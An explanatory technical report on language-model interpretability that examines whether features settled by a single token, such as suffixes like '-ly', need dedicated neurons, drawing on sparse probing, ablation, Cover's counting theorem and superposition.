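# Whether token-determined features need dedicated neurons in language models

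## What is a token-determined feature, and what is a dedicated neuron?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the network gets from the text to the probabilities, often by looking for where the network represents some property of the text. Some of these properties are simple, such as whether a word starts with a capital letter or ends in "-ly". In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) suggested that models are unlikely to give prefixes and suffixes neurons of their own, because the vector that the model looks up for each fragment already holds that information. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what counts as a neuron "of its own" and on which properties a single fragment determines.

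### One token's path through the model

Before the model computes anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Nearly all current large language models use byte pair encoding (BPE), according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026). BPE first splits a training corpus into chunks that roughly match words, numbers and punctuation marks. Starting from single bytes, it finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens inside the chunks, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its target size. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) gives rounded vocabulary sizes of 130,000 for Llama 3, 200,000 for GPT-4o and 250,000 for Gemma.

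A token type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a text can contain many occurrences of it. The space before a word is usually part of the token, so a common word such as "on" can have four types: "on" and "On", each with and without the space (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*).

For each token, the model looks up a token embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever that token occurs. The embedding is the first term of a running sum called the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers that follow as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (feed-forward) layer, which works on each position separately. Every layer takes a linear projection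 of the residual stream as its input and adds its output back to the stream. The embedding's contribution therefore stays available to later layers unless some layer adds a term that cancels it.

The neurons sit in the MLP layers. A neuron computes

a = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the residual stream vector after normalisation, w and b are learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function, in many models one called GELU, which is close to zero for clearly negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones. The neuron fires when a is well above zero. The layer then adds a times a learned output vector to the residual stream. In the Pythia models that the 2023 study examined, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, the smallest has 2,048 neurons in each of six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. The largest has 16,384 neurons in each of 32 layers and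 4,096 dimensions.

In Pythia, the attention and MLP layers within a block run in parallel, so each neuron in the first block receives only the current token's embedding and is a function of that token alone. In most other models, the MLP layer comes after the attention layer, so even neurons in the first block can depend on context.

### Features that one token settles

Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" to mean an interpretable property of the input that most humans would recognise. A feature is token-determined if its yes-or-no value at any position in any text depends only on the token at that position. Someone could therefore mark every entry in the vocabulary yes or no without seeing a text. Examples include whether a token begins with a space, is all digits, has "b" as its first letter, or ends in "ly".

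The 2023 study included eleven such features, including a leading capital, a leading space, all capitals and the presence of a digit. The researchers labelled them by running regular expressions over the raw token strings, and noted that a classifier could get every label right by sorting the tokens into two classes, without using context.

Whether a token is part of a French text depends on context, so it is not a token-determined feature. The string "die", for example, has the same embedding in English and German, and only the surrounding text shows which language it belongs to. Whether a token is the second word of "social security" also depends on context, but only on the word before it. To study such pairs, Gurnee and colleagues collected texts ending in the full pair as positive examples. Their negative examples kept one of the two words and changed the other, so that neither word alone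 was enough to identify the pair.

So far the distinction looks clean. It depends on the tokenizer, however, and tokenizers do not respect grammar. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) describes BPE as a statistical segmentation and not a linguistic one: a token need not be a word or a morpheme (the smallest unit of a word that carries meaning). Bostrom and Durrett (2020), in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining*, compared BPE with the unigram method, which starts from a large vocabulary and prunes it. The two cut the same words in different places:

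| Word | BPE | Unigram method |
|---|---|---|
| furiously | fur + iously | fur + ious + ly |
| Completely | Comple + t + ely | Complete + ly |
| tricycles | t + ric + y + cles | tri + cycle + s |
| suggestions | suggest + ions | suggestion + s |

BPE found only 12.9% of the morpheme boundaries in a reference segmentation of English words, and only 38.6% of the boundaries it drew matched the reference. Bostrom and Durrett attribute the first figure partly to the many common derived words that are single tokens. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues, who cite a figure of 75–90% for the share of chunks that become a single token after BPE training. So in ordinary English text, a suffix is mostly part of a larger token, and the identity of that token determines the suffix.

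When the tokenizer splits a word, a single piece may not determine the word's features. The spelling feature survives in "iously", which ends in "ly" wherever it appears. But "s" may end a plural noun, as in "tricycles", a third-person verb, or a surname in which it means nothing, and the model can tell which only from the tokens before it. A prefix is harder to identify because a model of this kind processes text from left to right. If "re" is its own token, the model hasn't yet seen the rest of the word and can only guess at that position.

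A tokenizer can also turn a context feature into a token-determined one. Liu and colleagues built a tokenizer that merges common phrases, so that "by the way" becomes a single token. If such a tokenizer merged "social security" too, a textbook example of a context feature would become identifiable from one token. Even under one tokenizer, a feature for a single word can be token-determined in some places and depend on context in others. Pythia's tokenizer encodes "Harvard" as one token after a space, but splits it into "Har" and "vard" without the space.

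### Spelling is not morphology

"Redo" and "red" both start with "re", but only "redo" has the prefix "re-". A regular expression can check whether a word starts with "re", because that is a string property. Having the prefix is a linguistic property, and checking it requires a dictionary or an English speaker.

Starting with the letters "re" and having the prefix "re-" can both be token-determined features. If "redo" and "red" are single tokens, each can be labeled yes or no for either feature. But the letters alone don't show whether "re" is a prefix, so a model that represents the prefix feature must have learned it from how the words are used in text. Similarly, "-ly" turns "quick" into an adverb, but it isn't an adverb suffix in "family" or "July".

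For a few words, the linguistic property of having a prefix depends on context even when the word is a single token. "Resent" can mean "feel bitter about" or "sent again", and "unionized" has the prefix "un-" in a chemistry textbook but not in a report on a strike. The string property of starting with "re" or "un" is the same in every context.

This distinction matters when reading experiments, because a researcher who labels tokens by their last two letters and one who labels adverbs are looking for different things, even if both call their label "-ly". In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) report a case where this difference appears inside a model. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that recur across texts and found one tied to the token "an". The whole group passed their tests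 on 20,339 prompts, of which 99.7% ended in "an", always as the article and never as a fragment of a longer word.

### How dedicated is dedicated?

A dedicated neuron fires for one feature and little else, so its activation alone indicates the feature. The literature uses the stricter term monosemantic for a neuron that fires for exactly one feature, and polysemantic for one that fires for several unrelated features. This report's definition of a dedicated neuron is looser to allow for occasional other triggers. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia that fires on French text but also on French names in non-French text, and they concede that ruling out very rare triggers is extremely difficult. They found simpler examples in their 2024 study of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, they found neurons that fire most strongly on the letter itself and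 more weakly on tokens that begin with it.

Sometimes a few neurons together can identify a feature that no single neuron can. In Pythia 1B, three neurons in one layer fire on "social security", but each also fires on many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" from other phrases almost perfectly. This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

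A small group of neurons can also arise in other ways. The feature "is an athlete" could be spread over several neurons that each respond to one sport. Each neuron would then be dedicated, but to something narrower than the researcher had in mind. The group that Shilov and colleagues found for "an" has six core neurons in six different layers. These neurons contribute much the same thing, so removing any one does almost no damage, while removing several does a lot. The same search also found a group of eight neurons for adverbial "-ly" and a group of nine for plural "-s".

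At the far end, the feature is a pattern across a whole layer, a weighted sum to which hundreds or thousands of neurons each contribute a little. No sharp line separates a small group from a layer-wide pattern. Gurnee and colleagues call two to five neurons fairly sparse and 10–20% of a layer fairly dense. In the largest Pythia model, 10% of a layer is more than 1,600 neurons, so it would be odd to call any one of them the suffix neuron.

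### Present, readable, relied upon

Three questions about a feature are easy to run together.

A feature is present in a vector if some function, however complicated, could recover it from that vector. A token-determined feature is present in the token embedding almost by definition, because the embedding identifies the feature's value as long as token types with different values have different embeddings.

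A feature is linearly readable from a vector if comparing a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a threshold shows whether the feature holds. A vector can fully determine a feature without making it linearly readable. Suppose a vector has two entries, each 0 or 1, and the feature is "exactly one of them is 1". A linear rule with weights u and v and a constant c would need u + c > 0 and v + c > 0 for the two yes cases, and c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0 for the two no cases. Adding the first pair gives u + v + 2c > 0, but adding the second gives u + v + 2c ≤ 0, so no such rule exists. Linear readability matters because a neuron's input is a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries. If a feature is linearly readable there, one neuron with suitable weights could detect it in a single step.

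To test whether a feature has a dedicated neuron, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activations. A dense probe can use every dimension or neuron, while a k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons. A good result at k = 1 suggests that a single neuron tracks the feature. If only a dense probe can recover the feature, it is probably spread across many neurons. Finding the best k neurons is hard because there are so many combinations, about 1.4 billion for three neurons in a layer of 2,048. Researchers therefore often begin by ranking neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the feature.

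Plain accuracy is a poor score for a rare feature. If 100 tokens in 10,000 end in "ly", a probe that always answers no is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore use precision, the share of the probe's yes answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 100 tokens have a feature and a probe flags 160 tokens, 80 of them correctly, the probe has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of about 0.62. High recall with low precision suggests that the neurons respond to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that they respond to something narrower.

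A probe cannot show whether the model's behaviour depends on particular neurons, since a neuron may track a feature without the rest of the network using that signal. The usual test is ablation, which sets the neurons to zero or another fixed value and measures how the predictions change. Shilov and colleagues call a group of neurons necessary if zeroing it shifts the next-token probabilities a lot, and sufficient if the probabilities hold when the group is kept and nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers are zeroed. They measure the shift by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and require at least 0.7 for necessity and at most 0.2 for sufficiency. Zeroing the six "an" neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four others that are active almost everywhere, out of 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave 0.053. The neurons are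 sufficient only in a limited sense, because the embedding, the attention layers and all the other MLP layers keep working throughout.

A neuron can be dedicated to a feature and still have very little effect on the model's predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a single French neuron in the smallest Pythia model, the model's loss (its prediction error) on French text rose by 8% on average. Zeroing a French neuron in the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2%.

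## Where does the claim come from, and what did the experiment find?

The claim about prefixes and suffixes comes from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It is a single sentence in a question-and-answer appendix, in reply to a question about negative results, and the study does not mention prefixes or suffixes outside that appendix. The main text covers two-word phrases, neurons for languages and programming code, and the effect of model size.

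According to the reply, two kinds of features "did not appear to be sparsely represented", meaning that no small set of neurons seemed to track them. These were particular prefixes and suffixes, and factual falsehood. Dense probes reached "fairly high accuracy" on both. Gurnee and colleagues "believe" that dedicated neurons are unlikely for affixes because affixes are "purely a property of single tokens" and the embedding already holds them.

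"Believe" is the right word for the claim that models do without affix neurons because the embedding already has the information. That claim is a conjecture, and the paper describes no test of it. The experiment bears on whether a few neurons are enough to identify an affix, but not on why they aren't.

### How the probes worked

The researchers ran the same procedure on seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them should reflect size, not data.

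The researchers first ran a model over labelled text and recorded each neuron's activation after the GELU. They chose this point because the layer's output is a linear function of these values, so later layers can use a weighted sum of them, unlike a weighted sum of the values before the GELU.

For each layer and feature, they then ranked the neurons by mean difference (how much higher their average activation was on tokens with the feature than on tokens without it) and kept the top 1,024 to save computing time. That is half a layer in the smallest model and one sixteenth of a layer in the largest. They trained a logistic regression probe, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, on these neurons. They then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained the probe on the rest, recording results with k neurons left for values of k from 256 down to 1. During training,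 they gave tokens with and without the feature equal total weight so that a probe could not do well by ignoring a rare feature. They measured F1 on held-out data, took the best layer in each model, and averaged over the features in each collection.

The experiment included control probes trained on k random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer. If probes trained on k selected neurons do no better than these controls, the individual neurons have no special connection to the feature.

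What counts as a good score for a sparse probe? A separate experiment in the same study gives a rough scale. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of picking the neurons and averaged the F1 scores over all models and features, using the best layer each time:

| How the neurons were picked | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| By mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
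| By the weights of a dense probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| By a solver that searches for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

For a typical feature in the study, the best single neuron scored about 0.83, and adding seven more raised the score by only 0.06 to 0.09. The method of choosing the neurons made little difference. This makes it less likely that the researchers missed good affix neurons because their search was crude, but they could still have missed some for individual features, since these results are averages over more than a hundred features.

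Probes on a single random neuron did surprisingly well, with an average F1 of 0.573. By comparison, a probe that labels every example positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share p of positive examples, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). In most of the study's collections, 11% to 26% of the examples were positive, so that F1 is between 0.20 and 0.41. Many neurons evidently carry a little information about many features, so a middling sparse-probe score for an affix would be little evidence on its own that the affix has a dedicated neuron.

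### What is missing for affixes

The paper gives no affix score at any k, so affixes can't be placed on this scale. Affixes are also missing from its tables of datasets and features, which range from French to LaTeX subscripts. The paper doesn't report which affixes Gurnee and colleagues tried, in which models and layers the probes did badly, or how common the affixes were in the test data, though they say that all their code and data are public.

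The last of these matters because F1 depends heavily on how rare a feature is. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of the tokens that end in "ly" and on 5% of the tokens that don't. If 26% of the test tokens end in "ly", the neuron's F1 is 0.88. If only 2% do, the same neuron's F1 falls to 0.41 because its false alarms outnumber its hits. In the collections that the paper does describe, the researchers kept the average share of positive examples at 11% or more, so they may have avoided this problem with affixes too.

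How rare the affixes were also affects how to interpret "fairly high accuracy". If they were rare, high plain accuracy would mean little, but with balanced data it would be a real success.

The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers labelled affixes. The phrase "purely a property of single tokens" suggests that they matched strings, as they did for capitals and digits. In that case, a neuron that detected adverbs very well would still have looked like a poor detector of "-ly".

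A conclusion about a whole set of affixes can also hide exceptions. If nine suffixes had a best single-neuron F1 of 0.5 and a tenth had 0.95, the average would be 0.545. Shilov and colleagues found neuron groups for "-ly" and "-s", so such exceptions are plausible.

The most important gap is that the conjecture is about what the embedding holds, but every probe the paper describes read MLP neurons. The dense affix probe therefore shows that many neurons together carry the information. It doesn't show that a linear probe could read the affix from the embedding, which the argument depends on to explain how later layers could work without an affix neuron.

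One might reply that the neurons in Pythia's first block receive nothing except the current token's embedding, so whatever they carry must come from there. This is true, but it only shows that the feature is present in the embedding, which nobody doubted. Neurons can turn a feature that is not linearly readable into one that is. Take the earlier example of a feature that no linear rule can identify, "exactly one of the two entries is 1". Call the entries x and y, and add two simplified neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise:

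a₁ = max(0, x + y)
a₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)

The weighted sum a₁ − 2a₂ equals 1 when exactly one entry is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on these neurons would classify every case correctly. If affixes were like this, the dense probe would be detecting a feature that the neurons had computed, and the embedding could not have made those neurons unnecessary.

According to the paper, the researchers applied the filter to the top 1,024 neurons in all their experiments, so a "dense" probe in the largest model would have read about 6% of a layer. That is still far too many neurons for any one of them to count as dedicated, but it is well short of the whole layer.

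The paper also reports no ablation for affixes, so it doesn't show whether models rely on particular neurons to handle them. For other features, good probe results didn't mean that the model relied on a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that tracked a person's gender, occupation, or whether the person was alive, but zeroing these neurons one at a time had very little effect on how well the model classified people. The researchers suggest that the model may have computed the fact before that point, or that other neurons may have served as backups.

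### Capitals, digits and leading spaces

The conjecture can be checked against other features in the same study. If a feature needs no dedicated neuron because the embedding already encodes it, then none of the token-determined features should need one, including the eleven plain-text features. These include whether a token has a leading capital, has a leading space, is all digits, contains non-ASCII characters, or is all whitespace. The researchers drew the examples at random from 10,000 passages of 256 tokens each.

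Gurnee and colleagues name only two kinds of features that did not appear to be sparse, and plain-text features are not among them. In the main text, they also report that the smallest models seem to have sparser representations of some of the simplest plain-text features than the larger models do, even though the largest model has about 43 times as many neurons.

Their example is text in all capitals. They write that dedicated circuitry for this feature would probably help a model of any size. But a large model might have separate neurons for different reasons a token is in capitals, such as being an abbreviation, a constant in Python code, or part of someone shouting on the internet. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons in the large model, where one was enough in the small model.

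The researchers expect an all-capitals neuron to be useful, which is hard to reconcile with what the same paper says about affixes. The embedding identifies whether a token is all capitals, just as it identifies whether the token ends in "ly". If that makes an affix neuron unnecessary, it should make an all-capitals neuron unnecessary too. The narrower neurons in large models are easier to defend, because whether "MAX" is a constant or a shout depends on context, which the embedding doesn't capture. This defense doesn't apply to the single broad neuron in a small model.

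The paper plots the best single-neuron scores for individual features but does not tabulate them, and its text gives no number for the plain-text collection. The case that these features are sparse therefore rests on the researchers' remarks about them and on the features' absence from the list of failures. This evidence raises a serious problem for the conjecture, but it doesn't measure the gap between capitals and suffixes.

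A good sparse score also doesn't show that a neuron is dedicated. In one of the study's examples, a neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of everything that made it fire. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to hurt the score. An all-capitals neuron could likewise respond to other text that the negative examples rarely include. The plain-text results therefore show that a token-determined feature can be sparse, and they make dedicated neurons plausible, but they don't prove that any exist.

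This is still enough to show that being token-determined can't fully explain the affix result. Some other difference must separate "-ly" from a leading capital. One candidate is frequency, since leading capitals are common, any particular affix is fairly rare, and small artificial networks tend to have dedicated neurons for common and important features. Another is that string labels may not match the categories the model uses.

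The study's grammatical features give some support to the second idea. They included past tense, plural number and gerunds, which English usually marks with "-ed", "-s" and "-ing". The labels came from text annotated for grammar, and for features such as verb tense the researchers compared verbs only with other verbs. The negative results don't include this collection either. A past-tense neuron should fire on "went" but not on "hundred", so it would produce both false positives and false negatives as a detector of words ending in "ed".

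Neurons don't always respond to standard grammatical categories. In the largest Pythia model, one neuron fired on every passive verb in the data, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles used to describe nouns. Another fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Either neuron would get a mediocre score on a label that matches only part of what it responds to. The affix probes may have failed for the same reason, but there is no way to tell without the affix dataset.

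### The other negative result

Gurnee and colleagues also used CounterFact, a dataset of true and false completions of factual statements, to look for a neuron that fires on the false ones. Sparse probes "performed quite poorly", much as they had for affixes, and the embedding cannot explain the poor result for falsehood. Accuracy kept improving as the researchers added neurons, reaching 90% in the best layer with about 1,024 neurons.

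The probe may have stopped improving at 1,024 neurons because the filter let through only that many, so the result doesn't show that falsehood takes about a thousand neurons to represent. The researchers also don't think the probe found a representation of truth. They suggest that it picked up a pattern of confusion that appears when a completion is unexpected.

Falsehood is not token-determined. "Paris" is a true completion of "The capital of France is" and a false one of "The capital of Italy is", but its embedding is the same in both. Even so, sparse probes did poorly on falsehood and a dense probe was fairly accurate, as with affixes. Since this pattern can appear when the embedding doesn't determine the answer, finding it for affixes is not good evidence that the embedding explains it.

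## Why might a feature in the embedding need no neuron?

Gurnee and colleagues gave a one-clause reason for the missing affix neurons, that the feature exists in the embedding, but did not say why this would make a neuron unnecessary. The argument is easy to reconstruct from how a transformer works, and most of it is sound. It is weakest in its use of "exists in the embedding", because an embedding can contain a feature in a form that later layers can't easily use.

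### From the lookup table to the later layers

The embedding is a table with one row per token type, and training can adjust each entry separately. The table can therefore store any property of a token, however irregular. For example, one entry in each row could record whether the token ends in "ly", with 1 for "quickly" and "family" and 0 for "quick". The model can then look up the property when it runs, so no neuron has to compute it. Training still has to set the entry row by row, because a token's number in the vocabulary doesn't indicate its spelling.

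In a real model, the reserved entry would be a direction, meaning a particular mix of all the entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that applying an invertible linear map to all the embeddings and undoing it in the weights that follow gives an identical model. So there is no reason to expect any single entry to mean something.

The residual stream then carries the row forward. After a few layers, the stream at that position is

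h = e + o₁ + o₂ + …,

where e is the token embedding and each o is the output of one layer. Leaving normalisation aside for now, a later neuron with input weights w receives

w · h = w · e + w · o₁ + w · o₂ + …

If a neuron's input weights point partly along the embedding's "-ly" direction, the feature raises or lowers the neuron's input. Elhage and colleagues call such features "linearly accessible". Suppose a neuron in the fourth layer helps predict an adjective after an adverb, as in "extremely cold". It can give some weight to the "-ly" direction along with its other inputs, so no extra neuron is needed. Attention layers also begin with linear maps, so they can copy the feature to later positions. A neuron that only detected "-ly" would add a signal that the residual stream already contains.

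Neurons are necessary for what the table can't do, such as combining tokens. The row for "security" is the same after "social" as after "national". Let x be 1 if the current token is "security", and let y be 1 if an attention layer has copied over the information that the previous token was "social". Both are 0 otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues give a simple neuron for this case:

ReLU(x + y − 1),

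where ReLU(z) is short for max(0, z). The neuron fires only when both words are there. The plain sum x + y would be a poor replacement. If the model used it to raise the score of "benefits" as the next token, "national security" would get half the increase that "social security" gets.

### How many features can a weighted sum read?

Every token-determined feature is present in the embedding almost by definition, even "this token's number in the vocabulary is prime". The argument that a feature needs no neuron requires the much stronger condition that a weighted sum of the embedding's entries gives the feature's value.

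A result usually named after the information theorist Thomas Cover shows how much stronger. Take N points in d dimensions and label each one yes or no. There are 2^N ways to do this. If no d + 1 of the points lie on a common hyperplane (the points are then in "general position"), the number of labellings that a weighted sum and a threshold can reproduce is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)],

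where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of n. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits the underlying theorem to several earlier authors and traces their proof back to the geometer Schläfli.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives the proof in a page. Add one point to N existing ones. Every readable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point costs one degree of freedom, so there are C(N, d − 1) labellings of this kind, and

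C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

Applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula. Orhan's version has no threshold, but Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that a threshold acts as one more dimension.

The share of labellings that are readable is C(N, d) / 2^N, which equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Every labelling is readable with d + 1 points or fewer, and exactly half are at N = 2(d + 1). Beyond that the share falls quickly, and it falls faster the larger d is. In 512 dimensions, the width of the smallest Pythia model in the 2023 study, half of labellings are readable at 1,026 points. More than 99.99% are readable at 900 points, and fewer than one in a million at 1,200.

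A vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁵¹ ways to label each token as having a feature or not. With a 512-dimensional embedding, only about 10¹²³⁸ of these labellings are linearly readable. That fraction equals the chance of getting at most 512 heads in 49,999 fair coin tosses. Even with 4,096 dimensions, as in the largest model in that study, the vocabulary could have only 8,194 tokens before fewer than half of all labellings were readable. A vocabulary of 50,000 would need around 25,000 dimensions to reach that halfway point. The embedding table can therefore make any one feature readable but not every feature at once, and a feature such as whether a token's number in the vocabulary is prime is almost certainly not readable.

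Real embeddings are structured, not randomly scattered. Reed and Marks note that points outside general position may allow far fewer readable labellings, so this structure can't raise the total above the formula's value. It does help with labels that follow it. For example, if all the tokens with a leading capital sit in one cluster and the rest in another, a weighted sum can separate them however many tokens there are. So when a feature that covers thousands of token types is readable, chance is a very poor explanation, and training must have arranged the vectors that way.

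The count is less decisive for affixes, because nearly all labellings split the vocabulary roughly in half, whereas a given suffix may mark only a few hundred token types. There are about 10⁷⁰⁵⁷ ways to choose 5,000 tokens out of 50,000, so only a tiny fraction of those choices can be readable in 512 dimensions. But there are fewer than 10¹²³⁸ ways to choose 500, so the formula rules nothing out for features that rare. It also counts only perfect separations, and a direction that got a few tokens wrong would be good enough for most purposes.

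### Four tokens in two dimensions

A vocabulary of four tokens is small enough to check by hand. Give each token a two-entry embedding (x, y):

| Token | x | y | xy | Is x positive? | Do the signs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 | yes | yes |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 | no | yes |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1 | no | no |

"Is x positive?" needs no neuron, because any later layer can read x directly. "Do the signs differ?" is the same as the earlier feature "exactly one entry is 1", with −1 in place of 0, so no weighted sum can read it. There are 16 ways to label the four combinations of signs yes or no, and Cover's formula gives C(4, 2) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 that a weighted sum can read. The other two are "Do the signs differ?" and its opposite, "Do the signs match?"

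Two neurons solve the problem:

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

The sum is 2 for B and C and 0 for A and D. Elhage and colleagues use the same construction to compute absolute values in their toy networks. In a transformer, one neuron would be enough, because x and y are still in the residual stream and a later layer can combine them with the neuron's output as 2 × ReLU(x − y) − (x − y), which has the same four values.

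If each embedding has a third entry equal to xy, a later layer can read the answer without a neuron. The entry is −1 for B and C and 1 for A and D, so the layer only has to give it a negative weight. All 16 labellings are now readable, as the formula predicts for four points in three dimensions. Multiplying x by y is nonlinear, but the model never has to do it because the product is already stored in the embedding table, where training put it.

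A model can represent a token-determined feature with either embedding dimensions or neurons. Embedding dimensions can't replace neurons for a feature like "social security", which depends on two tokens, because each row of the embedding table corresponds to a single token.

In the smallest Pythia model, one more neuron would add 512 input weights, 512 output weights and a bias, or 1,025 parameters. One more embedding dimension would add an entry to each of about 50,000 rows of the embedding matrix, plus an input and an output weight for each of the model's 12,288 neurons. That is some 75,000 parameters before counting the attention layers. This difference doesn't make it wasteful to represent a feature in the embedding instead of with a neuron, because the designers fix the number of neurons and dimensions before training starts, and training can't add more of either. A feature does take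 up room that other features could have used, but it doesn't have to take up a whole dimension.

### Storing features and computing them

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition. In representational superposition, which occurs mainly in the residual stream, the model stores more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions. In computational superposition, which occurs mainly in the MLP layers, a layer computes more features than it has neurons.

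An embedding can store more features than it has dimensions because their directions only need to be almost orthogonal. At most n directions can be exactly orthogonal in n dimensions, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n. Features stored this way can interfere with each other, because reading one also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

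In an extreme case, the 2023 paper packs any number of mutually exclusive features into two dimensions. For example, a token has only one first letter, so an embedding can represent the 26 possibilities as vectors spaced evenly around a circle of radius α. To test for a letter, we take the dot product of the embedding and that letter's vector. The result is α² for the right letter, α² cos(2π/26) for the letters next to it on the circle, and less for the others. If α is about 5.9, the first two values are 34.4 and 33.4, so subtracting 33.4 and applying a ReLU leaves 1 for the right letter and 0 for the other 25.

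A construction with 26 ReLU units can recover every first letter perfectly from two dimensions, but with 26 dimensions, one per letter, it would need no ReLU units. Gurnee and colleagues likewise note that their construction illustrates crowding in the residual stream, not among neurons, because it assumes as many neurons as features. It also requires that no two features occur together. A leading space can occur with any first letter, so it would need its own direction.

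The circle shows a gap in the argument that such a feature needs no neuron. Each letter counts as linearly readable because a straight line can separate its point from the other 25. But that separation requires a threshold, and the model uses neurons to apply thresholds. If a later neuron simply added the weighted sum for "b" to its other inputs, it would receive 34.4 from words starting with "b" and 33.4 from words starting with "a" or "c", depending on how the letters lie on the circle, which would barely distinguish them. For a model to do without the neuron, the weighted sum itself must differ clearly between tokens that have the feature and tokens that don't, and vary little within each group.

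Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, include this stricter condition in their definition of linear accessibility, which requires the weighted sum to come within a small error of the feature's actual value. They then calculate how many dimensions are needed to store m features when at most k are active at once. If the decoder may be nonlinear, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Linear reading can be done with k² log m, and they prove that it can't be done with much fewer. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading, whereas it roughly doubles them for a nonlinear decoder. Storing more features requires comparatively few extra dimensions, because m appears only inside a logarithm. Affixes suit this kind of storage because they add many features in total but only one or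 two to any particular token.

Computing in superposition is harder to analyse than storing features in it. Interference between stored features is the overlap of their directions, but neurons apply a nonlinear function to the mixture, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that the extra interference is not well understood. There is good evidence that computing in superposition can work, at least in small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 separate inputs, although 40 neurons would cover only 20 inputs at two neurons each. Each neuron served a single input when the inputs were always active, but all the neurons served many inputs when each input was active 0.1% of the time. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a layer that computes whether both features in a pair are present, for far more pairs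 than it has neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives lower bounds on the number of neurons that such computations require.

There may be no neuron for the affix "-ly" because the embedding already supplies that feature. Computational superposition offers a rival explanation, in which many neurons compute "-ly" together and each also contributes to other features. In both cases, a probe on one neuron would do badly and a probe on a thousand would do well.

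### Between the embedding and the layer that uses it

Even a feature that is clear in the embedding must still be readable when a later layer uses it. In the sum w · h, the term w · e never changes, but each layer may add something along the same direction, and those additions can outweigh the feature or cancel it. Normalisation makes this worse because the model rescales the whole stream to a standard size before each layer's linear map, which shrinks the embedding's contribution when the other layers' outputs are large. In the smallest Pythia model, ten layers have already written to the same 512 dimensions by the time the last block reads them. The last block also has to prepare a prediction of the next token, for which the current token's spelling may no longer matter, so training puts little pressure on the model to preserve the feature there.

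Interference has to stay low as well. Write aⱼ for the direction in which the model stores feature j, zⱼ for how strongly that feature is active, and bᵢ for the weights that read feature i. The reading is then

z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ).

For this to be close to zᵢ, the product bᵢ · aᵢ must be close to 1 and the others close to 0. Garg and colleagues stress that this constrains how one feature's reading weights relate to the other features' storage directions, but not how the storage directions relate to each other. The direction for "ends in 'ly'" may be very similar to the one for "is an adverb", as long as the weights that read the spelling are nearly at right angles to the adverb direction.

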